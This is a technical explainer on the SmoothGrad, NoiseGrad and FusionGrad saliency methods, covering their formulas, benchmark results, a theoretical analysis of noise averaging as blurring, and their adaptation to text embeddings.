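# SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad explanations for text and time-series models

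## How noise-averaged explanations work on image classifiers

SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad are procedures for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. Each runs an existing explanation method many times with random noise and averages the results. SmoothGrad adds the noise to the input, NoiseGrad adds it to the network's weights (the numbers set by training), and a third procedure, FusionGrad, does both. Their inventors' main tests, published between 2017 and 2022, all used image classifiers, which are networks that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes.

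### Attribution and gradient saliency

Noise-averaged explanations are attributions, which score each input feature by how much it mattered to one prediction. In an image, the features are the pixels, and the scores are drawn as brightness in a heatmap over the picture. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write the model as a function $f$ that turns an input $x$ of $d$ numbers into one number, such as the score for the class "dog", and the attribution as a vector $\phi(f,x)$ of $d$ numbers. They argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, for example about what to compare the input with or which other inputs count as its neighbours. SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad also require choosing the kind and amount of noise.

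The simplest attribution method is gradient saliency, which scores each input feature by the derivative of the model's output with respect to that feature. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to deep image networks. They began with an easier case, a classifier that computes its score for class $c$ as a weighted sum of the pixel values in an image $I$:

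$$S_c(I) = w_c^{T} I + b_c$$

Here the size of each weight in $w_c$ shows how much the matching pixel counts. A deep network computes nothing so simple, but close to any particular image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it, and the derivative supplies the weights:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The vector $w$ is the gradient. Each entry is the rate at which the class score would change if one pixel value changed slightly and everything else stayed fixed. Backpropagation, which also computes derivatives during training, gives all the entries in a single backward pass, so a map takes very little compute. A colour pixel has three values and so three derivatives, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the one with the largest absolute value.

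Such maps do carry information about where an object is. Simonyan and colleagues combined them with a segmentation step for the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge and had a top-5 error of 46.4 percent. The winning system had an error of 29.9 percent, but it was trained on the localisation task, while theirs was trained only on class labels.

### Why raw gradient maps look noisy

A raw gradient map looks mostly like speckle, with bright pixels clustered loosely around the object and scattered across the background. The usual explanation starts with the ReLU, the most common activation function in image networks, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of ReLUs is piecewise linear, so its gradient stays constant while the same units are on and jumps when a small change in the image switches a unit on or off. Two images that look identical to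 people, and that the network puts in the same class, can therefore have quite different gradients. David Balduzzi and colleagues found in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) that the gradients of standard feedforward networks increasingly resemble white noise as layers are added, and that residual networks, which have shortcut connections around their layers, show this effect much less.

This account was not well established in 2019. According to *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019), researchers had built a whole series of methods on causes that nobody had rigorously verified. That paper proposed instead that networks fail to filter out irrelevant features during the forward pass. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) traced the fine-grained artefacts mainly to max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) tested the ReLU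 most directly, in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They trained the same architecture with ordinary ReLUs and with a smoothed version, and measured the grain of the resulting maps by their average spatial frequency. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the smoothed version lowered this frequency from 0.390 to 0.202 on the paper's scale. The sharp corners of the ReLU therefore account for a good part of the speckle, at least in plain convolutional networks.

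The speckle may not be error. Mehrpanah and colleagues hold that it reflects the network's real dependence on fine detail, whereas *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) leaves open whether it reflects features of the model or only a weakness of the method. If Mehrpanah and colleagues are right, removing the speckle also removes accurate information about the network.

### SmoothGrad

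Several techniques already built on the plain gradient map when Daniel Smilkov and colleagues presented theirs in *SmoothGrad* (2017), as a simple way to make such maps look sharper. Write $E(x, f(\cdot;\hat W))$ for the attribution that some base method, for instance gradient saliency, computes for input $x$ and a network with trained weights $\hat W$. SmoothGrad is then

$$E_{SG}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E\big(x+\xi_i,\, f(\cdot;\hat W)\big), \qquad \xi_i \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma_{SG}^2 I)$$

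SmoothGrad adds independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma_{SG}$ to every value in the image. It then runs the base method on the noisy image, leaving the network unchanged and keeping the same target class even if the network now predicts another. It repeats this $N$ times with new noise and averages the $N$ maps pixel by pixel. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) summarizes the steps as perturb, compute gradients, and average. The order matters because averaging the noisy images first would roughly recover the original image.

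### NoiseGrad and FusionGrad

NoiseGrad grew out of a puzzle about SmoothGrad. Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, noticed that the amount of noise which works best for SmoothGrad also costs the classifier a good deal of accuracy. Many of the noisy copies must then lie across the decision boundary, the border in input space where the predicted class changes. They guessed that the averaged map improves because it picks up gradients from near that border, where the score changes most steeply. In that case one could leave the picture alone and move the border instead, by disturbing the network:

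$$E_{NG}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} E\big(x,\, f(\cdot;W_i)\big), \qquad W_i = \hat W\cdot\eta_i, \quad \eta_i \sim \mathcal N(1,\sigma_{NG}^2 I)$$

NoiseGrad multiplies each weight in the network by its own random number, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma_{NG}$. The base method then explains the clean image using the altered network. NoiseGrad does this for $M$ independent sets of random numbers and averages the resulting maps. Because the noise is multiplicative, it scales with the weight. At $\sigma_{NG}=0.2$, a weight of 2 typically changes by 0.4, a weight of 0.01 by 0.002, and a weight of zero not at all.

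The formula has a Bayesian motivation. Training produces one set of weights, but many other sets would fit the training data nearly as well, and a posterior distribution describes how plausible each set is. Ideally, NoiseGrad would sample networks from a flattened ("tempered") version of that distribution. Doing this properly takes a lot of computation, so Bykov and colleagues used multiplicative noise instead, which they call quite crude. They compared it with two more careful approximations on a ResNet-18 (a residual network with 18 layers) and the PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs, and saw only slight differences between the maps.

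FusionGrad nests one procedure inside the other:

$$E_{FG}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} E\big(x+\xi_j,\, f(\cdot;W_i)\big)$$

For each of $M$ noisy networks, the base method explains $N$ noisy images, and the final map averages all $M\times N$ attributions. (The equation as printed in *NoiseGrad* has $M$ and $N$ the other way round, against the paper's own definition of the two letters. With ten of each, the setting the paper recommends, nothing depends on it.)

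### How much noise, and how many samples

For SmoothGrad the noise level, meaning the standard deviation of the noise, follows the range of values in the image at hand:

$$\sigma_{SG} = \alpha\,\big(\max(x)-\min(x)\big), \qquad 0.1 \le \alpha \le 0.2$$

An image whose pixels run from 0 to 1 thus gets noise with a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.2. Bykov and colleagues used 0.2, which gave the best SmoothGrad maps in most of their experiments. A known flaw in the rule is that Gaussian noise is unbounded, so some noisy pixels end up darker than black or brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that nearly every SmoothGrad map contains extra noise from this source, in a proportion of up to 12.62 percent. The version in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* keeps every noisy image within the valid pixel range.

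Weights have no natural range of this kind, so Bykov and colleagues set the noise level by its effect. They define the relative accuracy drop as

$$AD(\sigma) = 1 - \frac{ACC(\sigma)-ACC(\infty)}{ACC(0)-ACC(\infty)}$$

where $ACC(\sigma)$ is the classifier's accuracy under weight noise of level $\sigma$, $ACC(0)$ its original accuracy, and $ACC(\infty)$ the accuracy of pure guessing. The drop is 0 when the noise does no harm and 1 when it reduces the network to chance. The recommendation is to raise $\sigma_{NG}$ until the drop reaches about 5 percent. Take a ten-class network with 98.5 percent accuracy, where chance is 10 percent. It has 88.5 points to lose, 5 percent of that is about 4.4 points, and so the right noise level is the one that brings accuracy down to roughly 94.1 percent. Anyone who applies the rule needs labelled examples on which to measure accuracy.

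The 5 percent figure is empirical. Bykov and colleagues plotted map quality against the drop in accuracy for several architectures, and quality generally rose until the drop reached about 5 percent, then declined. They used the same artificial dataset as in their main experiment, so the main experiment is not an independent test of the rule.

*NoiseGrad* gives different procedures for setting FusionGrad's noise levels in its main text and appendix. The main text says to find each level by its own rule and then halve it. The appendix sets the input noise at the lower bound of 10 percent and adjusts the weight noise until the two together cause a drop of about 5 percent. The sample numbers also differ. The main text calls 10 samples sufficient for both methods, while the appendix gives 25 to 50 for NoiseGrad and 10 noisy networks times 10 noisy images for FusionGrad. The random error of an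 average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so going from 10 to 50 cuts it by a little more than half.

### The main experiment: digits on photographs

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a real photograph, since a network may recognise a boat by the water around it. Bykov and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the location of the evidence is known. They shrank handwritten digits from MNIST to 16 by 16 pixels, rotated them by up to 15 degrees, and pasted them onto 32-by-32 colour photographs from CIFAR-10. Because the photographs were chosen at random, the background doesn't help the network identify the digit, so a good attribution should fall on the digit. They used a ResNet-9, with absolute gradient saliency as the base method, and tested on 256 random images.

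The experiment has four scores. Localization is the share of the top-ranked pixels that lie inside the 16-by-16 box around the digit, counting as many top pixels as the box contains:

$$\text{localization} = \frac{|\,\text{top-}K\text{ pixels} \,\cap\, \text{box}\,|}{|\,\text{box}\,|}, \qquad K = |\,\text{box}\,|$$

The box covers a quarter of the image, so a random ranking would score about 0.25.

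Faithfulness is how well an attribution matches what the model relies on. It is measured here with a deletion test, which blackens a random set of 32 pixels, records how far the class score falls, and adds up the attributions of those pixels. This is repeated 100 times per image, and the faithfulness score is the correlation between the falls and the attribution totals. If the attribution is faithful, sets with a high total should cause large falls. One weakness, acknowledged in the paper, is that images with blackened pixels are unlike the training images.

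Robustness is the largest change in the attribution over ten slightly perturbed versions of the image, and here a lower number is better. Sparseness is the Gini index, the measure that economists use for unequal incomes. With the $n$ absolute attributions sorted from smallest to largest and written $a_1$ to $a_n$,

$$G = \frac{2\,(a_1 + 2a_2 + \dots + n\,a_n)}{n\,(a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n)} - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

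It is 0 if all pixels have equal attribution and close to 1 if a few pixels have nearly all of it. Bykov and colleagues consider a high value good, arguing that people cannot understand an explanation that involves too many features.

| Method | Localization (higher is better) | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Robustness (lower is better) | Sparseness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.7315 | 0.3413 | 0.0763 | 0.6272 |
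| SmoothGrad | 0.8263 | 0.3465 | 0.0590 | 0.5310 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.8349 | 0.3635 | 0.0224 | 0.5794 |
| FusionGrad | 0.8435 | 0.3697 | 0.0153 | 0.5721 |

FusionGrad does best on the first three scores, and the plain gradient does best on the last. In localization, SmoothGrad alone improves the score by 0.095, and adding weight noise improves it by less than 0.02 more. In faithfulness, the best and worst methods differ by only 0.028, while the scores for single images have a standard deviation of about 0.15. Bykov and colleagues report that FusionGrad's advantage is statistically significant, which is possible for such a small advantage because their test compares the methods image by image.

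Robustness improves by far the most, by a factor of five. It is also the least informative score for judging whether a map is correct, because a map that never changed would score perfectly.

With gradient saliency, sparseness fell by 0.096 under SmoothGrad and by about half as much under NoiseGrad and FusionGrad. Bykov and colleagues remark that any perturbation naturally degrades sparseness, but their appendix suggests that this depends on the base method. With Integrated Gradients, which sums gradients along a path from a blank reference image to the actual one, sparseness on the same digits rose from 0.7641 without noise to 0.8199 with FusionGrad.

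### Other image results, then and since

With noise levels set by the rules, NoiseGrad located the digits better than SmoothGrad on all six architectures in the same study, though on a ResNet-18 the scores were 0.963 and 0.962 (area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect). When Bykov and colleagues tuned the noise levels for the best localization, SmoothGrad's input noise and NoiseGrad's weight noise could perform about equally well, and only combining them did better. Part of NoiseGrad's lead over SmoothGrad may therefore come from how well each rule sets its noise level.

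On ImageNet photographs, with a ResNet-18 and gradient saliency, localization rose from 0.548 for the plain gradient to 0.688 with SmoothGrad, 0.685 with NoiseGrad and 0.747 with FusionGrad. Faithfulness stayed close to zero throughout, between 0.021 and 0.041. (For Integrated Gradients, the ImageNet faithfulness values repeat those of the digit experiment to the last decimal, presumably a copying error, and are best left out of account.)

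A later independent comparison, *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025), used SmoothGrad and FusionGrad as baselines for its own method on 1,000 ImageNet images and three architectures. On a ResNet-50, the deletion-based faithfulness score rose from 0.241 for the plain gradient to 0.331 with SmoothGrad and 0.344 with FusionGrad. Localization, measured with a different score, barely changed (0.634, 0.640 and 0.634, in the same order). FusionGrad also did not show the large gain in robustness. Its maps were less stable than SmoothGrad's on the ResNet-50 (0.855 against 0.639, lower being better), and less stable than the plain gradient's on VGG, an older convolutional network. The data and settings differ from those of Bykov and colleagues, so these results do not refute theirs, but the ranking in the table above clearly does not hold everywhere.

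The third architecture was a vision transformer, a relative of the networks that process text. Its faithfulness score did not improve (0.105 for the plain gradient, 0.096 with SmoothGrad, 0.101 with FusionGrad), although localization rose a little. Mehrpanah and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad lowered the grain of the maps only from 0.222 to 0.221 on another vision transformer, compared with a fall from 0.263 to 0.247 on a ResNet-50. Maps from such networks may have less speckle for the averaging to remove.

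### The claim to generality

The three formulas require only an input made of numbers, a network with weights, and a base method that returns a score per feature, so they are not limited to images. In *NoiseGrad*, published in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in June 2022, Bykov and colleagues wrote that they wanted to investigate NoiseGrad and FusionGrad next on time-series prediction and natural language processing. Anna Hedström, one of the two lead authors, made a stronger claim in a release by BIFOLD, the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data. She said the team designed the methods for many kinds of network, base method and data, "regardless of whether the input is an image, text, or number". That is a fair description of the design, but the paper's evidence for better attributions came entirely from image classifiers. Two of its noise rules also depend on what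 such classifiers offer, namely pixel values with a common range and class labels for measuring a loss of accuracy.

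## What averaging over noise computes

Averaging makes an attribution map look cleaner, but not necessarily more accurate. When the base method is the plain gradient, SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of a blurred version of the model. How well that gradient describes the original model depends on what the blurring removes.

### The gradient of a blurred model

Take a model $f$ that returns one number, and write $s$ for the noise level on the input. The blurred model $f_s$ returns the average output of $f$ over a Gaussian cloud of inputs around $x$:

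$$f_s(x) = \mathbb E\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, s^2 I)$$

The distribution of the noise does not depend on $x$, so one can differentiate inside the average:

$$\nabla f_s(x) = \mathbb E\big[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the value that SmoothGrad approaches as the number of noisy copies grows. According to Sarpong and Commey, this holds when $f$ is locally integrable and its gradient grows no faster than a polynomial. A ReLU network meets these conditions despite its sharp corners, because its output has no jumps and its gradient takes only finitely many values. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), who introduced AdaptGrad in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, reach the same result by writing SmoothGrad as a convolution, the sliding weighted average that photo editors use to blur a picture.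 SmoothGrad applies this blur to the model's response and adds only noise to the input.

### What the blur removes

Any reasonably behaved function is a sum of waves, so it is enough to know what blurring does to one wave. Frequency in this context means how fast the model's output oscillates as an input value changes. It does not mean how fast a picture or a time series varies from one position to the next. For a wave of frequency $\omega$,

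$$\mathbb E\big[\sin(\omega(x+\varepsilon))\big] = \sin(\omega x)\,\mathbb E[\cos \omega\varepsilon] + \cos(\omega x)\,\mathbb E[\sin \omega\varepsilon] = e^{-s^2\omega^2/2}\,\sin(\omega x)$$

The second term vanishes because positive and negative noise are equally likely. The wave keeps its shape, but its amplitude is multiplied by $e^{-s^2\omega^2/2}$, which is close to 1 for slow waves and close to 0 for fast ones.

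Consider a model with one input, a steady slope and a small ripple:

$$f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(50x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + 5\cos(50x)$$

The ripple changes the output by at most 0.1 but dominates the gradient, which swings between −4 and 6. With $s = 0.05$, the factor is $e^{-3.125} \approx 0.044$, so the ripple's amplitude in the gradient falls from 5 to about 0.22, and the slope of 1 is unchanged. With $s = 0.02$, the amplitude would fall only to 3.

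The ripple was a real property of the model, however. If $x$ moves from 0 to 0.01, the output rises by 0.058, close to the 0.06 implied by the plain gradient of 6. If $x$ moves from 0 to 0.5, the output rises by 0.49, a rate of about 1. The plain gradient therefore describes the effect of tiny changes, and the averaged gradient better describes the effect of larger ones, so choosing $s$ partly means choosing what size of change to explain.

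*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) describes this as a band-pass filter, which lets through a middle range of frequencies. Taking a gradient multiplies a wave by its frequency $\omega$ and so amplifies fast waves, while noise suppresses them. For signed gradients, the combined factor is $\omega e^{-s^2\omega^2/2}$, which peaks at $\omega = 1/s$. Changing the noise level $s$ moves the peak, so two SmoothGrad maps of the same prediction can emphasise different pixels without either containing an error.

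An actual SmoothGrad map also contains sampling error. In the example, the gradients at the noisy points have a standard deviation of about 3.5, so an average of 50 has a random error of about 0.5, more than twice the ripple that remains. On an ImageNet photograph, Zhou and colleagues saw the map settle at around 50 to 70 noisy copies. They attribute the noise that remained to noisy pixel values outside the valid range, not to sampling error. Their remedy, AdaptGrad, sets each pixel's noise level in proportion to its distance from the nearer end of the range, so a mid-grey pixel gets a lot of noise and a pure black one gets none.

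### The link to LIME

The averaged gradient is also a regression slope. LIME is an explanation method that queries a model on many altered copies of an input and fits a simple model to the answers. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, study a stripped-down version called C-LIME, which adds Gaussian noise to the input and fits an ordinary linear regression. They prove that with unlimited samples C-LIME and SmoothGrad give the same attribution. For noise of equal size on every feature, the score of feature $i$ is

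$$\phi_i = \frac{\operatorname{cov}\big(f(a),\,a_i\big)}{s^2}, \qquad a \sim \mathcal N(x, s^2 I)$$

where $a$ is a noisy copy of the input. The formula contains no derivative, and it holds for models that output any real number as well as for classifiers.

In experiments with small networks on one simulated and two real tabular datasets, the two explanations were nearly identical with as few as 100 noisy copies. Agarwal and colleagues also bound the number of copies SmoothGrad needs for a given accuracy. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so a long input does not by itself require many more copies.

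The regression view also shows a limit of signed averages. Suppose the model's output peaks at a feature's current value and falls off equally on both sides. The best-fitting line is flat, so SmoothGrad scores the feature at zero, although changing it in either direction would lower the output. In their spectral analysis, Mehrpanah and colleagues likewise note that averaging over noise that is symmetric around the input captures only the part of the model that is antisymmetric around it.

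### Averaging magnitudes

All of this depends on averaging the gradients with their signs intact. Agarwal and colleagues do this, but many implementations take absolute values first, and Sarpong and Commey write SmoothGrad that way. As Sarpong and Commey note, the average of absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed version of the model.

In the example, the ripple's positive and negative swings cancel in the signed average, which stays between 0.78 and 1.22. Taking the absolute value of each gradient before averaging prevents this cancellation, and the average of $|f'(x+\varepsilon)|$ is about 3.25 ± 0.06 everywhere. This average is also smooth, and a map of it would look clean, but most of its size comes from the ripple. Taking a norm before averaging has the same effect, which matters for text because each token's gradient is a vector, and the norm is a common way to reduce it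 to one score.

Two variants of SmoothGrad use magnitudes on purpose. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients across the noisy copies. With $g$ for the gradient at a noisy copy, a standard identity connects them:

$$\mathbb E[g^2] = \big(\mathbb E[g]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(g)$$

The left side is SmoothGrad-Squared. On the right, the first term is the square of signed SmoothGrad and the second is VarGrad. In the example, the values are roughly 13.5 = 1 + 12.5. VarGrad measures the fluctuation that signed SmoothGrad removes, so it gives every feature a score of zero when the model is linear.

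Mehrpanah and colleagues recommend squared gradients and give a formula in which noise damps the fast waves there as well. A single wave is enough to contradict it. For $f(x) = a\sin(\omega x)$,

$$\mathbb E\big[f'(x+\varepsilon)^2\big] = \frac{a^2\omega^2}{2}\Big(1 + e^{-2s^2\omega^2}\cos(2\omega x)\Big)$$

Noise damps only the second term, which depends on where $x$ lies along the wave. The first term grows with the square of the frequency at every noise level. (The published formula multiplies the spectra of the model and the noise, but the derivation requires a convolution.) None of this affects their examples of SmoothGrad-Squared maps that change with the noise level, but the band-pass explanation applies only to signed averages.

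### The decision-boundary hypothesis

Bykov and colleagues did not think that averaging out erratic gradients fully explained SmoothGrad. They guessed that large noise helps by collecting gradients from near the decision boundary, and this idea led to NoiseGrad. A simple classifier shows that their guess is compatible with the blurring identity. Suppose the probability of a class is $p(x) = 1/(1+e^{-10x})$, with the boundary at $x = 0$. At $x = 1$ the model is almost certain and the slope is only about 0.0005. With $s = 0.5$, some noisy copies land near the boundary, where the slope reaches 2.5, and the average slope rises to about 0.13. Blurring has turned the steep step into a gentler slope that extends as far as $x = 1$. The effect depends on which output is being explained. If the base method differentiates the log-odds, here $10x$, the slope is 10 everywhere and the noise has no effect.

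The disagreement is about whether blurring improves the maps by removing ripple or by spreading out steep steps. Bykov and colleagues' main evidence is that map quality peaks when the noise lowers accuracy by around 5 percent. This doesn't settle the question, because quality would also peak if moderate noise removed the ripple and stronger noise began to erase the broad structure.

A similar identity holds for NoiseGrad, where the average of signed gradients over noisy networks is the gradient of those networks' mean output. This differs from blurring over inputs, as Bykov and colleagues saw on a toy problem with two input features. Where the plain gradient is constant across a region, SmoothGrad leaves it constant, while NoiseGrad's gradients vary slightly from point to point.

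Tests on a forecasting model would distinguish between the two accounts, because such a model predicts a number and has no class boundary. If the benefit comes from removing ripple, noise should help to the extent that the model's output has ripple, and the right noise level should depend on how fine the ripple is. A linear forecast would gain nothing, since its gradient is the same everywhere. If the benefit comes from the boundary, the improvement should shrink or disappear, because large noise has no boundary to reach, except where the forecast itself changes abruptly at some threshold. The 5 percent rule for NoiseGrad would also lose its justification, because it is based on classification accuracy, which a forecasting model does not have.

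### Removing features and retraining

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much the unfamiliar look of damaged images distorts a deletion test. Removing a random 90 percent of the pixels from ImageNet photographs reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. A new network trained on images with the same damage reached 63.53 percent, so most of the drop came from the images' unfamiliarity.

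Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), therefore trains new networks. It ranks the pixels of every training and test image with the attribution method, replaces the highest-ranked share with the average colour, trains five networks from scratch on the modified images and records their accuracy. A good ranking puts the informative pixels first, so lower accuracy after their removal is better. SmoothGrad and its variants averaged over 15 noisy copies of each image. The table gives the accuracy in percent after removing the top 90 percent of pixels, with the plain gradient as the base method, on datasets of bird and food photographs.

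| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Plain gradient | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02 | 83.14 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 9.23 | 15.69 |

SmoothGrad does worse than the plain gradient, and both do worse than chance. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad do far better than chance, as they also did on ImageNet, with 11.09 and 10.41 percent. Hooker and colleagues explain that these two are so similar because, for many images, the gradient's mean is small compared with its fluctuations, so the variance makes up nearly all of the mean square.

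The benchmark result is weaker evidence against SmoothGrad than it looks, because the benchmark ranks signed values. Removing the top 90 percent leaves the pixels with the most negative averages, which can matter as much as the most positive ones. The same study ran the reverse test, keeping only the top-ranked pixels. With the top tenth of SmoothGrad's ranking, a new network reached 64.64 percent accuracy on Birdsnap, almost the same as with the bottom tenth (65.02) and far above a random tenth (about 38). SmoothGrad had apparently put informative pixels at both ends of its ranking. It also beat SmoothGrad-Squared (55.32 percent) in this reverse test, although Hooker and colleagues consider the test a poor way to tell methods apart.

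Squaring the plain gradient removes its sign, but without averaging this made it only slightly better than chance, so the large gain requires both noise and magnitudes. The published results don't include the fair comparison, which would be a ranking by the magnitude of the signed average.

ROAR also does not measure faithfulness to the original network, because the retrained network may use information that the original ignored. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the positions of the missing pixels are a clue. A bird can still be recognized from the shape of the hole or from the outline of the pixels that remain.

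### More faithful, or only smoother

Tests without retraining give smaller differences. On ImageNet, Mehrpanah and colleagues removed single pixels in order of importance and obtained deletion scores of 0.179 for SmoothGrad and 0.157 for SmoothGrad-Squared, where lower is better. They ranked the signed maps by their negated values because of a minus sign in their derivation, which makes the SmoothGrad score hard to interpret. They also warn that independent Gaussian noise cannot account for the structure of other kinds of data, such as time series. Their analysis does not cover NoiseGrad.

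Zhou and colleagues judged AdaptGrad by eye and by four measures: consistency with what the model has learned, invariance to a constant shift of the data, sparseness, and the entropy of the map. The last two describe the map's appearance, and none of the four tests whether the highlighted pixels drive a particular prediction. The 12.62 percent they report for the extra noise in SmoothGrad is the share of noisy pixel values that fall outside the valid range, not the amount of speckle those values cause.

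Work from 2025 and 2026 treats smoothness and faithfulness as separate goals. In their paper on the trade-off between complexity and faithfulness, Mehrpanah and colleagues call the distortion from replacing the model with a smoothed substitute the "explanation gap". *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) avoids a substitute by smoothing the network's internal feature maps during training. Combined with adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to mislead the network, this made gradient maps more stable and largely preserved their sparsity and faithfulness. The plain gradient then describes the network actually in use, but the method requires retraining the model.

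The evidence that SmoothGrad's averaging makes an existing classifier's attributions more faithful is mixed. Faithfulness barely changed in Bykov and colleagues' digit experiment but clearly improved in Satkiewicz and colleagues' later comparison on a ResNet-50. In remove-and-retrain tests, the variants that keep the gradient fluctuations did better than plain averaging, which cancels them.

### Why averaging improves robustness scores

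Averaging over input noise improves an attribution's robustness score whether or not the attribution is good. The smoothed attributions for two nearby inputs are averages over two Gaussian distributions, which mostly overlap if the inputs are close together compared with the noise level.

Agarwal and colleagues turn this into a theorem. If the model's gradient never exceeds a length $G$, then

$$\lVert E_{SG}(x) - E_{SG}(x')\rVert \;\le\; \frac{G}{2s}\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

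Doubling the noise level halves the bound, and apart from the maximum gradient nothing about the model enters into it. (The constant is too small. For $f(x) = |x|$, where $G = 1$, the smoothed gradient changes at a rate of $0.80/s$ at zero, not $0.5/s$. The dependence on $1/s$ is correct.)

Their experiment shows that such a score can reveal little. They compared each input with ten neighbours, drawn with a standard deviation of 0.1 per feature, and computed the explanations with noise of standard deviation 1. For the company bankruptcy dataset, which has 15 features, the distributions of noisy copies around a company and a typical neighbour overlap by about 85 percent. As expected, the largest change in the explanation approached zero on all three datasets as the number of noisy copies grew.

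The theorem does not cover weight noise, but a similar argument applies to ReLU networks. Each noisy network has its gradient jumps in slightly different places, so averaging over $M$ networks replaces one large jump with many of about $1/M$ the size. This happens in both trained and untrained networks. Averaging would therefore produce roughly the fivefold improvement in robustness seen with FusionGrad even if the maps had become no more accurate.

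## Adding noise to text

SmoothGrad requires an input that can change by small amounts. A pixel's brightness can change from 0.50 to 0.53, but text reaches a model as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, each represented by its index in a fixed vocabulary. There is no token between indices 2,003 and 2,004, and the tokens at those two indices may be unrelated. The model's output also has no derivative with respect to an index, so even the plain gradient must be computed with respect to something else.

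### From tokens to embeddings

The usual workaround starts one step further into the network, where the model has looked up each token's embedding, the vector of numbers that represents it. From there on the computation is continuous, and SmoothGrad runs as follows:

1. Look up the embeddings of all tokens in the text.
2. Add independent Gaussian noise to every number in every embedding.
3. Run the rest of the network and backpropagate the chosen output to the noisy embeddings.
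4. Combine the derivatives for each token into one score.
5. Repeat with new noise and average the scores.

*AllenNLP Interpret* (2019), a paper presenting a toolkit for explaining text models, reports that SmoothGrad takes about ten lines of code on top of the plain gradient. SmoothGrad adds noise to the embedding vector looked up for each word in the text, not to the embedding matrix, whose entries are weights. Two occurrences of the same word therefore receive different noise.

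Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, used this procedure to find which source word a translation model relied on for each word it produced. For a closer analogy to pixels, they start with a word's "one-hot" vector, which has a 1 at the word's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the embedding matrix by this vector gives the word's embedding. The one-hot vector's entries run from 0 to 1, as pixel values do, but its zeros only mean that the word is not some other word, whereas a 0 in an image is a black pixel and may matter. Ding and colleagues therefore keep only the 1.

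One-hot vectors are a poor place to add noise. Noise on the single 1 would only stretch or shrink the word's embedding. Ding and colleagues want more randomness per word, so they add noise to the embedding itself. Noise on every one-hot entry would mix in the embeddings of all the other words in the vocabulary. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) reports an average length of 1.410 for 29,528 token embeddings in BERT, a widely used language model from 2018. With a noise level of 0.15 on every entry, the random mixture of all those embeddings would have a length of about 37 and would overwhelm the word's own embedding.

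### One score per token

Backpropagation returns a vector of derivatives for each token, with one derivative for each number in the token's embedding. Here $g$ is this gradient, $e$ is the embedding and $d$ is the number of dimensions. The table shows the common ways of reducing $g$ to a single score, with the result for $g = (3, -4)$ and $e = (0.1, 0.2)$.

| Rule | Formula | Example | Can be negative |
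|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | $\sqrt{\sum_j g_j^2}$ | 5 | no |
| Squared norm | $\sum_j g_j^2$ | 25 | no |
| Mean absolute gradient | $\frac{1}{d}\sum_j \lvert g_j\rvert$ | 3.5 | no |
| Gradient times embedding | $\sum_j g_j e_j$ | −0.5 | yes |

The first three rules measure how strongly the output reacts to a change in the embedding, whatever the direction. Gradient times embedding measures the reaction to one particular change, a lengthening of the word's own vector. Ding and colleagues derive it from the one-hot view. If $p$ is the probability of the output word and $z_s$ the one-hot entry for the source word $s$, the chain rule gives

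$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial z_s} = \frac{\partial p}{\partial e_s}\cdot e_s$$

The dot product of the gradient and the embedding is also a first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. The estimate is exact in a linear model, and *SmoothGrad* gives the same justification for multiplying an image gradient by the pixel values. However, the score depends on where zero lies. A black pixel always scores zero, even when the object is a black ball, and a word whose embedding is perpendicular to the gradient scores zero however sensitive the model is to it.

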